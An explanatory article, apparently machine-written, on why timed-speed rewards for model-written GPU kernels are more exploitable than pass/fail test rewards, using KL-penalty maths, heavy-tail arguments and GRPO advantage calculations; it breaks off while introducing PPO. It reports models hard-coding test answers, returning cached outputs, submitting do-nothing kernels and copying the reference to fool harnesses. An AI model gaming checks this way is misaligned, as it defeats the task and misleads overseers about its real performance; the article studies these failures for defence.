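# Why measured-speed rewards are more fragile than pass/fail test rewards

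## Rewarding code for passing tests and for running fast

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers widely use this method to improve the code that language models write, because a computer can score a program by running it. Usually the reward depends only on whether the program passes a set of tests, which check correctness. When developers also want fast programs, they add a reward for speed, which they measure by timing the program on a real machine. Models have found ways to collect both kinds of reward without doing the task. There are reasons to expect the speed reward to be easier to exploit, although test-based rewards also have a long record of exploits.

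In each training step, the model writes several programs for a programming task. Researchers call the model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers. The scoring software, called a harness, runs each program, checks its output and, where speed counts, times it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely and programs like the low-scoring ones less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, the size of each adjustment depends on the program's advantage, which is roughly how far its score lies above or below the average for the same task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, ran this loop with 64 problems at a time and 16 programs per problem over 768 updates, for a total of almost 800,000 programs. Nobody can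 read that many, so the training depends entirely on the harness's scores.

### The pass/fail reward

Code is conventionally given a pass/fail reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test for the task and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0, the same as one that crashes. The main weakness of this reward as a training signal is that all 16 programs may fail on a hard problem, which leaves the algorithm nothing to compare. Some teams therefore reward the fraction of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards across three base models and two algorithms, and the fractional reward did not reliably produce a better model. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a single attempt passed all the tests 46.4% of the time after training with the pass/fail reward and 44.2% after training with the fractional reward.

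Tests can also score larger jobs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes turning code changes from GitHub into training tasks. The model gets a description of the problem and the project as it stood before the change. The team accepts tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. It notes that developers widely regard the pass/fail signal as the most reliable reward for this kind of work.

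### GPU kernels and KernelBench

Most research on speed rewards concerns kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). These chips do most of the computing in modern AI. Training or using a language model means running a fairly small set of kernels an enormous number of times, so a modest speedup in one of them adds up. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, and that this alone cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. Meta already has an automatic kernel-writing system in production, and *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system achieves speedups of 1.25 to 17 times. The alternative is to have experts write the kernels, but such experts are scarce and the work can be slow. After Nvidia released its Hopper GPUs, specialists needed two years to adapt FlashAttention, a kernel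 on which most large language models depend.

The usual benchmark is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 250 tasks built from real machine-learning code. A hundred tasks involve a single operation, a hundred involve a short sequence of operations, and fifty involve a complete model architecture. In each task, the language model receives a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, along with the exact shape of the inputs. It must write a new program that computes the same thing in less time.

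The harness first checks the output by running both programs on five sets of random inputs and comparing the results. The check allows some numerical error, called the tolerance, because correct kernels can differ slightly in rounding. Ouyang and colleagues settled on five rounds after a trial with 100 generated kernels, in which each kernel was correct on either all 100 random inputs or none. This is good evidence that five rounds are enough to catch ordinary bugs, but weaker evidence about kernels from a model that is being trained against the check.

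The harness then does three warm-up runs, times each program 100 times, and takes the mean. The speedup is the time of the reference program, called the baseline, divided by the time of the new program. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the new program takes 1, the speedup is 2x.

KernelBench began purely as an evaluation. Its main metric is the share of tasks on which a model writes a correct kernel whose speedup over PyTorch exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at 1x, a kernel that is 10% faster counts as much as one that is 100 times faster. Later teams looking for a training signal used the raw speedup ratio as the reward.

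In early 2025 the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than one task in five. Scores have risen a great deal since, but how much of the rise is real depends on the measurement. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that code written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the standard protocol. When they let the PyTorch baseline use a hardware feature that practitioners normally switch on, and added hidden inputs to the output check, the average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

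### The measured-speed reward

A measured-speed reward is one that the harness computes from the running time of the code, usually on condition that the code passes a correctness check. The standard example comes from Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, who trained an open model of 32 billion parameters on 180 KernelBench tasks. They scored each kernel like this:

score = 0.3 + (baseline time ÷ kernel time), if the kernel is correct

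score = 0, if it is not

Suppose the PyTorch reference takes 2 milliseconds. The table compares what four kernels would earn under this formula and under a pass/fail reward.

| Kernel | Running time | Speedup | Pass/fail reward | Kevin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | any | none | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, slower than PyTorch | 4 ms | 0.5x | 1 | 0.8 |
| Correct, as fast as PyTorch | 2 ms | 1x | 1 | 1.3 |
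| Correct, faster than PyTorch | 1 ms | 2x | 1 | 2.3 |

The pass/fail column treats the three correct kernels alike. Kevin's score ranks them, which is the reason for having it: a team that wants fast kernels has to tell the model somehow that the last row is better than the second. The same column also keeps climbing. A kernel that took a tenth of a millisecond would score 20.3, and the formula has no line at which the payment stops. (A plain copy of the reference program would score about 1.3, and models in early training runs handed in exactly that.)

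The 0.3 is a bonus for correctness, which Baronio and colleagues chose by trial. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on producing correct kernels and did little to explore ways of making them faster, and its reward levelled off and then declined. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. In the simplest version of their training, the model writes 16 kernels per task and the score above is the reward. The final version lets the model revise its kernel over four turns and credits each turn with the discounted scores of later turns. In tests on 100 new tasks, with 16 parallel attempts at each and eight turns per attempt, the model found a correct kernel for 56% of tasks before training and 82% after it. The mean speedup of its best kernels rose from 0.53x to 1.10x. Training on this reward therefore improved the model, despite the reward's faults.

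Other teams define the reward differently. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the speedup ratio without a correctness bonus. *CUDA Agent* (2026) compares two rewards, one of which gives the ratio for a correct kernel and −1 for an incorrect one. All of these rewards depend on measured runtime.

### Reward hacking

An exploit is a way of raising the score without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is the use of exploits. What counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted, which the reward only approximates. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the reward that a model trains on a proxy for the true reward, and defines the proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If any policy is possible, a proxy that genuinely differs from the true reward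 is unhackable only when one of the two gives the same reward for everything. Neither tests nor timers come close to meeting this condition, so fragility is a matter of degree.

Under a pass/fail reward, the simplest exploit is to hard-code the answers. For example, if the task is to write a program that finds the shortest route through any map, a model that can see the test cases can pass by writing a program that only recognises the test maps and prints the expected answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with most of the tests visible. On the well-posed problems, hard-coding was uncommon, at 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 33.3% and 44.4%. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense because an agent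 that cannot pass honestly has more to gain from cheating.

A comparable exploit under a measured-speed reward is to return a stored result. The harness runs the same kernel many times, so a program can compute an answer once, save it, and return it almost instantly on later runs. Li, Wang and colleagues found their model doing this. The output check should have rejected the stored answers because the input numbers had changed, but in a few cases the old answer was close enough to the new one to fall within the tolerance.

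The two exploits have much in common, and pass/fail rewards can also be exploited. Before it added countermeasures, the Qwen Team measured a "hacked resolved rate" of 28.57% across three versions of a software-repair benchmark, against 40.22% for clean solutions. With better task filtering and monitoring of the agents' behaviour, the hacked rate fell to 0.56%. Speed rewards are more fragile only if they have a weakness that test rewards lack or have to a lesser degree.

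Three things may explain why measured-speed rewards are more fragile than pass/fail test rewards. First, the speedup ratio has no practical ceiling, so an exploit can score far higher than any legitimate optimization. Second, the code being timed runs on the same machine as the timer and can interfere with the measurement. Third, the correctness check used alongside the timer is often loose, so a program can skip part of the work, still pass, and get extra reward for the time it saved.

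### Three senses of "more fragile"

"More fragile" can mean that exploits are easier to find. A model discovers an exploit only by happening to write one, so this depends on how many exploits there are and how likely the model is to produce them. It can also mean that exploits receive higher rewards. Under a pass/fail reward, a hard-coded answer scores 1, the same as an honest solution, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a kernel that returned its input unchanged and registered a speedup of 374x. Finally, it can mean that exploits do more damage to training, leaving the model worse at the real task than a sound reward would have.

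Evidence about how easily models find exploits doesn't necessarily show how much an exploit can increase the reward or how much damage it does, and the same is true of evidence about either of the other two. A benchmark that counts cheating mostly shows how easily models find exploits. The reward formula determines how much an exploit can increase the reward, but not how often a model will find one. Damage is the hardest to establish, because that requires comparing two training runs that differ only in the quality of the reward.

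*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares models trained with pass/fail rewards on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with rather weak tests, with models trained on the same exercises with stronger tests. The weak tests accept certain wrong programs every time, so a model could in principle learn to write those programs and reliably receive the reward. After 400 training steps, the models trained with the stronger tests were ahead by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out problems. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin the experimenters had set in advance. In this case, the weak tests did almost no measurable harm. The result covers simple exercises and a reward that never exceeds 1, and it does not carry over to a reward under which a wrong program can receive many times as much as a correct one.

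## Why an exploit can outscore every honest solution

An exploit can at best tie with an honest solution under a pass/fail reward, but it can score higher under a speedup ratio. If a task's baseline is already well optimized, the best honest kernel may run only 1.2 times as fast, because a correct program still has to read its inputs, do the arithmetic and write its results. A program that skips this work or makes the timer record too short a time isn't bound by those limits, and could score 18 on the same task.

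Training responds to how much higher one score is than another, as well as to which is higher. We can see the effect of the gap most simply by working out which policy training would reach if it ran to completion.

### The odds under a KL penalty

Developers who train on an imperfect reward often add a KL penalty, which is a charge for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its starting probability, then average over the answers the trained model gives. A coefficient β sets the price, and training maximizes

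average reward − β × KL divergence

Shifting a little probability towards an answer gains that answer's reward and costs β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become. At the best policy this balance must be equal for all answers, since otherwise a further shift would help. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum is unique and that no answer the starting model could give ever drops to zero probability. For any two answers, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

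new odds = starting odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

Suppose the starting model writes a certain exploit once for every 10,000 honest solutions. The exploit scores 18 and the honest solutions score 1.2. The 18 is a false speedup that Li and colleagues reported from CUDA-L1 before they closed a timing loophole. With β = 1, the difference of 16.8 multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(16.8), or about 20 million, which puts it ahead by about 2,000 to 1. Under a pass/fail reward, both kinds of answer score 1, so the difference is zero and the odds stay at 1 to 10,000 for any positive β.

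A higher β makes the optimal policy less likely to use the exploit, but it also weakens the incentive to write faster code. The right-hand column of this table shows how strongly the optimal policy prefers an honest 2x kernel to an honest 1x kernel when the two start out equally likely.

| β | Exploit (18) against honest (1.2), starting at 1 to 10,000 | Honest 2x against honest 1x, starting even |
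|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 2.2 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 350 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,900 | 1.1 to 1 |

At β = 10 the exploit is still rare after training, but the model barely favors a kernel that is twice as fast. Even that setting fails against a larger false score. The do-nothing kernel that Zhang and colleagues found in KernelBench-Verified registered 374x. With the same starting odds and β = 10, training would leave it favored by more than a trillion to 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, a KL penalty only counteracts the reward and needs careful tuning. When the reward is a speed ratio, β has to be set for the largest false score that any program could obtain.

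A reward that mixes real and false gains behaves the same way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a true part and a spurious part, both of which appear in the exponential. In the paper's small example, training lowers the true success rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

Some kernel training has no KL penalty at all. Baronio and colleagues set the coefficient to 0 for Kevin so that the model could move freely away from its starting point. They later tried coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 because long runs were ending in nonsensical output, and found that the penalty slowed learning without making it more stable. (GRPO rescales the scores within each group first, so those values are not on the same scale as the β in the table.)

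With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however rare that answer was at the start, but training can only reach this policy if it samples the answer at least once. In an idealized model of training, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that the log-odds between two outcomes change at a constant rate. If that rate equals the difference in their rewards, training for longer has the same effect as lowering β. The log-odds of an exploit over another answer would then grow 84 times as fast when the exploit scores 16.8 points more as when it scores 0.2 points more.

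### Where the tie fails

The odds rule protects honest solutions under a pass/fail reward only if they were common to begin with. Suppose that on a hard task the starting model writes an honest solution once in a million attempts and an exploit once in 10,000, so exploits outnumber honest solutions 100 to 1. Pass/fail training doesn't change that ratio, but it makes both more likely at the expense of answers that fail. With β = 0.05, the odds of any passing answer relative to any failing one grow by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. Nearly all of the model's answers then pass, and 99% of them are exploits.

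Baronio and colleagues ran into this problem when an early 7-billion-parameter model kept submitting the PyTorch reference, sometimes wrapped in code that fell back on it when the model's own kernel crashed. They explain that when a model cannot write correct kernels, the hacked ones are probably the only answers with a positive score, so training reinforces them disproportionately. Because a copy is no faster than the original, the speed part of the reward contributed little to the problem, and a pass/fail reward with the same checks would also have been vulnerable. Their main remedy was to start with a stronger model, which wrote honest kernels often enough for them to compete with the hacked ones.

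When the KL coefficient is 0, any mixture of passing answers is equally good under a pass/fail reward, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows. The reward neither pushes the model towards an exploit nor pulls it back if it drifts there by chance. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such drift in small experiments, which trained very simple text models on this kind of reward from eight random starting points. In all eight runs, nearly every output became valid while the variety of outputs collapsed. "The odds do not move" therefore describes the ideal policy, and real training can depart from it.

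The remaining asymmetry is still large. Under a pass/fail reward, an exploit can take over a task only if it starts out more common than honest solutions or benefits from drift. Under a speed ratio, it can start out 10,000 times rarer than honest solutions and still take over because it scores higher.

### The tail of a speed ratio

The score of 18 was only an example. The highest possible false score depends on what happens when a measured time is close to zero.

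Write the speedup as R = c/T, where c is the baseline's running time and T is the measured time of a program that the starting model wrote. R exceeds some large value r exactly when T is below c/r. Let f be the probability density of T, and suppose that f(0), its value near zero, is positive. This means that the model has some chance of writing programs whose measured time is as short as one likes. Then

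P(R > r) = P(T < c/r) ≈ f(0) × c/r

Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and one program in 10,000 measures below 0.1 milliseconds, with those times spread evenly down to zero. The density f(0) is then 0.001 per millisecond, and the formula gives P(R > r) ≈ 0.01/r. The probability of a speedup above 100x is 1 in 10,000, and the probability of one above 1,000x is 1 in 100,000. Each time the speedup doubles, the chance of exceeding it only halves.

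This makes the mean of R infinite. The density of R at large r is about f(0)c/r², so large speedups contribute to the mean the integral of r × f(0)c/r², which is f(0)c times the integral of 1/r. That integral grows without limit. Speedups between 1,000x and 2,000x add as much to the mean as speedups between 100x and 200x, and so does each further range from r to 2r.

The result depends on how the density f behaves near zero. If f falls to zero in proportion to T, the chance of exceeding r shrinks like 1/r² and the mean is finite. The distribution is still heavy-tailed, though, because a power law decays more slowly than any exponential, which makes extreme values more likely than any exponential bound allows.

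Each task needs a minimum amount of work, so an honest program's run time can't get arbitrarily close to zero, and its speedup has a ceiling. The very short times, and the tail of very large speedups they produce, come from exploits and faulty measurements.

In practice, measured times also have a floor, because even a program that does almost nothing takes some time to launch on the GPU. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of coding agents that wrote kernels for an Nvidia B200. The lightest cases took about 0.002 milliseconds, a limit set by launching and scheduling. With that floor and a 10-millisecond baseline, the speedup cannot exceed 5,000x. Its mean is therefore finite, but a bound of 5,000 offers little protection when honest kernels score between 1 and 3.

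The average score before training barely reflects this problem. In the example, all speedups above 10x add only about 0.07 to the starting model's mean score. Two programs in a million would register the timer's minimum time and score 5,000. If training raised those programs to 1% of the model's answers and kept the other answers in the same proportions to each other, the average reward would rise by 50, while the KL divergence from the starting model would be under 0.08.

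The logarithm of the speedup, by contrast, has an exponential tail, which counts as light. The chance that ln R exceeds x is the chance that R exceeds exp(x), which is about f(0)c × exp(−x). In the odds example at β = 1, the exploit's advantage becomes ln 18 − ln 1.2, so its odds rise by a factor of 18/1.2 = 15, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 670. This makes a logarithm attractive as a remedy, alongside caps and milestone rewards. It does not restore the tie, because the exploit still scores higher, and at β = 0.25 the odds would favor the same exploit by 5 to 1.

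### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty can protect training from errors in the reward. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human ratings, but the mathematics is general. They write the reward as the sum of the answer's true utility and an error. For a speed exploit that returns a wrong result, the true utility is zero, so the whole score is error.

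The paper's central theorem says that if a starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from that model, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target and stays within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all answers scoring above t to k/t. Each of those answers scores more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly k or more. The KL divergence is at most about k/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

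The tail 0.01/r from the earlier example illustrates this construction, assuming a timer with an extremely low floor. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy gains about 10 points of average reward by raising the probability of scoring above the threshold from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.06. With a threshold of 100,000, raising that probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 again gains about 10 points or more, but the divergence is only about 0.0006. When the true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves it practically unchanged. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while the model does no better at the real task than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

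The same conclusion follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward ÷ β) and divides by the sum of these products. If the reward is heavy-tailed, that sum is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists and there is always a better one further out in the tail.

For this part, Kwa and colleagues need only assume that the reward depends on nothing but the finished text and that the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. The first assumption holds when a harness scores a completed program. If the measured time has positive density at zero and the timer has no floor, the speed ratio fails the second assumption because its mean is infinite. With a floor, the ratio is bounded and so not strictly heavy-tailed. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently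 large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. That plausibly includes a ratio that can reach 5,000, but not a reward of 0 or 1.

The theorem is about an answer's average reward over repeated scorings, so it matters whether a high score comes from the program itself or from chance. Any kernel could get an unusually fast timing by chance, so such timings give the policy no particular program to learn. But the policy can learn to write a program that reliably makes the timer report too short a time, because that program's average reward is high.

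The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence and the reward would both grow large. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. The highest-scoring text their search found for one model was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the timer example, raising the exploits to 1% of answers produced a KL divergence of less than 0.08 and raised the average reward by 50. Kevin had no KL penalty, and restoring one would not have been a dependable safeguard.

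Other results in the paper are more reassuring, but they assume that the error is independent of the true utility, meaning that the size of the error is unrelated to the quality of the answer. Under this assumption, if both are light-tailed and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty increases the true utility without limit. Independence is a reasonable assumption for random timing noise but not for exploits. A search for high scores finds programs that score highly because they skip the work, so large errors come with low utility.

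Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. In their example, only answers of middling quality have errors, and those errors are light-tailed and average out to zero. Selecting for ever higher scores still yields middling answers, because only their scores can be raised by error. A light tail, such as the one a logarithm gives, therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome when exploits are available.

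El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent in two cases. In the first, both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, and selecting for a high measure still raises the goal without limit. In the second, the gap is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, and the goal falls towards its minimum of zero as the measure rises. This case looks much more like a speed exploit, but it is a single constructed example and its exact rates need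 not apply to kernels.

One response is to replace the KL divergence in the penalty with the Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). The Rényi divergence increases far more when a very rare answer becomes common. Raising the share of timer exploits from two in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of less than 0.08, but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 3.9. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a family of heavy tails in which the chance of exceeding r falls like exp(−r^θ), with θ between 0 and 1. A power law such as 0.01/r is heavier than anything in that family, so a guarantee for a speed ratio would have to rely on the timer's floor. Guarantees for the ordinary KL penalty are still missing, and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement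 Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) lists heavy-tailed settings as future work.

### How large reported speedups get

Even after Li and colleagues added countermeasures against exploits, the speedups they reported for CUDA-L1 were very uneven. Across the 250 KernelBench tasks on an Nvidia A100 GPU, the median was 1.42x and the middle half of the results lay between 1.17x and 2.25x. The mean was 3.12x, and the largest speedup, 120x, accounted for about 15% of it. When they ran the same kernels on the newer H100, the median fell to 1.32x, but the largest speedup rose to 368x and accounted for 38% of the mean of 3.85x.

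These figures cover one selected kernel per task, so they don't measure the tail of the distribution across all the kernels the model wrote, but they do show how much a handful of tasks can shift an average. The design of some tasks also makes extreme scores possible. Zhang and colleagues excluded three KernelBench tasks because the correct output is zero for every input. A kernel that only writes zeros is correct on those tasks and can be extremely fast.

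Known exploits have scored even higher. Luo and colleagues saw speedups above 1,000x in early runs on a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, a common component of large language models. The agents had noticed that the harness reused its inputs, so their kernel returned stored outputs. The team then banned such shortcuts. The same agents' best honest kernel for the task reached 92.68x, less than a tenth of the false score, after about a billion tokens of work in total, including work before the ban.

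Rejecting every speedup that looks too good would also reject some real ones. CUDA-L1's best-documented case is a 64x speedup on multiplying a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference program builds the full N-by-N matrix, zeros included, and multiplies it by an N-by-M matrix, which takes on the order of N²M operations. CUDA-L1's version multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes on the order of NM operations. The result is mathematically the same for all inputs, and anyone can check the saving by counting operations. Sakana AI reported in 2025 that its own kernel-writing system had gained at least 50x on diagonal matrix multiplication.

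The 64x kernel deserves its high score, so the speed ratio works here as its designers intended. The case also shows that the largest possible honest speedup varies greatly between tasks. It is high when the reference program is wasteful and close to 1x when the reference is already efficient. An exploit's score depends much less on how much the reference could be improved.

The size of a speedup alone doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Luo and colleagues, who had rejected the false scores above 1,000x, also reported a legitimate speedup of 1,101x on a different kernel, with individual cases as high as 5,366x. That kernel picks out the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens in a text for a later step. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, all of them qualify, so the kernel skips the scoring, while the PyTorch reference still does it. The do-nothing kernel in KernelBench-Verified also skipped its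 work, but its shortcut gives the right answer only when no input is negative. Telling the two kernels apart requires knowing whether the shortcut gives the right answer for every input the task allows.

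## How one extreme score steers training and search

Training moves towards the best policy through many small updates, and each update uses only a few sampled answers per task. GRPO raises or lowers each answer's probability according to the sign and size of its advantage, which it calculates as

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

where the group is the set of answers to one task. Both Kevin and CUDA-L1 trained with this formula.

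### One exploit in a group of sixteen

Suppose the reward is the speedup and the model writes 16 kernels for a task. Fifteen are legitimate, with speedups spread evenly from 0.9x to 1.5x, and one is an exploit with a measured speedup of 18x.

Without the exploit, the fifteen honest kernels have a mean score of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.185. The fastest would get an advantage of +1.62 and the slowest −1.62, a gap of about 3.2. Adding the exploit raises the mean to 2.25 and the standard deviation to 4.07. The exploit's advantage is 15.75 ÷ 4.07, or 3.87, and the honest kernels' average advantage falls to −0.26. The fastest honest kernel now gets −0.18 and the slowest −0.33, a gap of only 0.15. The update therefore favors the exploit and pushes down every honest kernel, with almost no distinction between the better and worse ones.

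Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that this pattern is general. In a group of G answers, as one score grows, its advantage approaches √(G − 1), the other advantages approach −1/√(G − 1), and the differences among those others vanish. For 16 answers the limits are 3.87 and −0.26, and a score of 18 already brings the advantages very close to them. A false speedup of 374x would also get 3.87, but it would shrink the gap between the honest answers to 0.007. Beyond a certain point, a larger false score removes more of the remaining signal without pushing the model harder.

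The squared advantages in a group add up to the group size unless all the scores are equal. *TRiMS* (2026) notes this identity for pass/fail rewards, but it holds for any scores. In this group of 16, the exploit alone accounts for 15 of the total.

Li, Tian and colleagues also measured the effect on 5,000 groups of saved rewards, each covering 16 answers. They shifted one reward per group by roughly 110 times the typical spread within a group. The remaining answers kept 3.6% of the original contrast between their advantages, compared with about 4.5% in the kernel example. The researchers did not retrain a model on the altered rewards, so the test covers only the calculation of advantages.

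The exploit also reverses the sign of some advantages. Seven of the honest kernels are faster than 1.2x and would otherwise have had positive advantages, but the exploit makes them all negative. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) tested the effect of such reversals by flipping the signs of randomly chosen advantages while training a small model on school mathematics. Accuracy fell steadily as more signs were flipped, and flipping 5% of them reduced it by about 4%. In kernel training, the reversals would occur only in groups that contain an extreme score, so the total damage depends on how often such scores appear.

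A legitimate outlier has the same effect on its group. CUDA-L1's 64x kernel for diagonal matrices would get an advantage of 3.87 among fifteen ordinary kernels, and the differences between the ordinary kernels' advantages would almost disappear. The strong push toward the fast kernel is desirable in this case, but losing those differences is still a drawback.

When the model revises its work over several turns, an exploit also raises the rewards of earlier kernels. Baronio and colleagues added 0.4 times the next turn's score to each turn's reward, 0.16 times the score after that, and so on. If their model, Kevin, wrote an exploit scoring 18 on its fourth turn, an honest 1.2x kernel on the third turn would receive about 8.4 before the correctness bonuses. Because they normalized over 64 kernels per task (16 attempts of four turns each), the largest possible advantage was √63, or about 7.9.

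### The same exploit under a pass/fail reward

With a pass/fail reward, all sixteen kernels score 1, so the standard deviation is zero. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) states the usual convention for such a group, which is to set every advantage to zero, so the exploit is not reinforced.

But if the exploit is the only kernel that passes, its advantage is again 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a passing answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes, which is √15 here. Kevin's early small model was in roughly this position because it could rarely write a correct kernel.

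The table compares the two rewards in three groups of sixteen. An incorrect kernel scores 0 under both.

| The other fifteen kernels | Advantages under pass/fail | Advantages when the exploit scores 18x |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen honest, 0.9x to 1.5x | All 0 | Exploit +3.87, honest −0.26 on average |
| Seven honest at 1.2x, eight incorrect | Exploit +1, honest +1, incorrect −1 | Exploit +3.84, honest −0.11, incorrect −0.39 |
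| Fifteen incorrect | Exploit +3.87, incorrect −0.26 | Exploit +3.87, incorrect −0.26 |

In the middle row, the pass/fail reward raises both the honest kernels and the exploit. The speed reward lowers the honest kernels even though they are correct, and it cuts the gap between correct and incorrect kernels from 2 to 0.28. A single exploit can therefore weaken what the model learns about correctness as well as speed.

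Normalizing scores within a group limits how strongly training can reinforce any one kernel, and the limit is the same under both rewards. With pass/fail rewards, an exploit reaches that limit only when every other kernel in the group fails. Those failures all have the same score, so there is no ranking among them to lose. With a speed ratio, an exploit nearly reaches the limit whenever its score is far above the rest, and normalization then erases most of the ranking among the honest kernels.

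How often this happens depends on how rare the exploit is at the start. Kevin's final run sampled 20,480 kernels over 40 steps, with 8 tasks per step. If one kernel in 10,000 were an exploit, the run would contain about two, and the model might never learn it. At the same rate, a run of 800,000 programs would contain about 80, and probably more, because each large update toward the exploit makes it more likely to appear again.

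### Advantages without the division

Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which describes training models to write kernels for AMD's GPUs, lists this choice as critical. In the example, the exploit's advantage becomes 15.75 and the honest kernels' advantages average −1.05.

Skipping the division multiplies every advantage in the group by 4.07. The advantage gap between the best and worst honest kernel grows from 0.15 to 0.6, but the exploit's advantage is still about 26 times that gap. Skipping the division also changes how much this group counts relative to groups from other tasks. With the division, the squared advantages in each group add up to 16. Without it, they add up to about 265 in this group and only about 0.5 in a similar group of honest kernels. There is also no longer a cap on the advantage, so a false speedup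 of 374x would get an advantage of nearly 350.

For a pass/fail reward, skipping the division by the group's standard deviation has the opposite effect, lowering the advantage of a lone pass from 3.87 to 0.94. *TRiMS* finds that this division amplifies lone passes too much, and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also changed the baseline in *DR. KERNEL*, where they trained models to write kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language. They compared each kernel's score with the average score of the other kernels in its group, a method called leave-one-out. The usual group mean includes the kernel's own score, so a rare high score raises the baseline it is compared with. They show that this multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N in a group of N.

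In the example, leave-one-out raises the exploit's advantage from 15.75 to 16.8 and moves the honest average from −1.05 to −1.12. It multiplies every advantage in the group by the same factor, which is 16/15 here but grows as the group shrinks, reaching 2 when only two kernels remain. Later turns often have fewer valid kernels, so a rare high score there counts for considerably more than it would with an ordinary mean. This helps the model learn from a rare success, but it also reinforces any exploit that gets past the checks.

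Liu and colleagues limited the risk by counting any speedup above 3x as 3x and by rejecting submissions that never ran a Triton kernel. With the rejection rule in place, their model trained with leave-one-out beat a version trained with the ordinary group mean, which stopped improving after about 200 steps. When they switched off the rule, training with leave-one-out stalled after about 50 steps. They did not report a run with the ordinary mean and no rule, so the results don't show how much leave-one-out worsens the effect of exploits.

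### PPO's value function and clipping

GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, called the value function or critic, to predict the score, and the advantage is roughly the actual score minus this prediction. *CUDA Agent* uses PPO for kernels.

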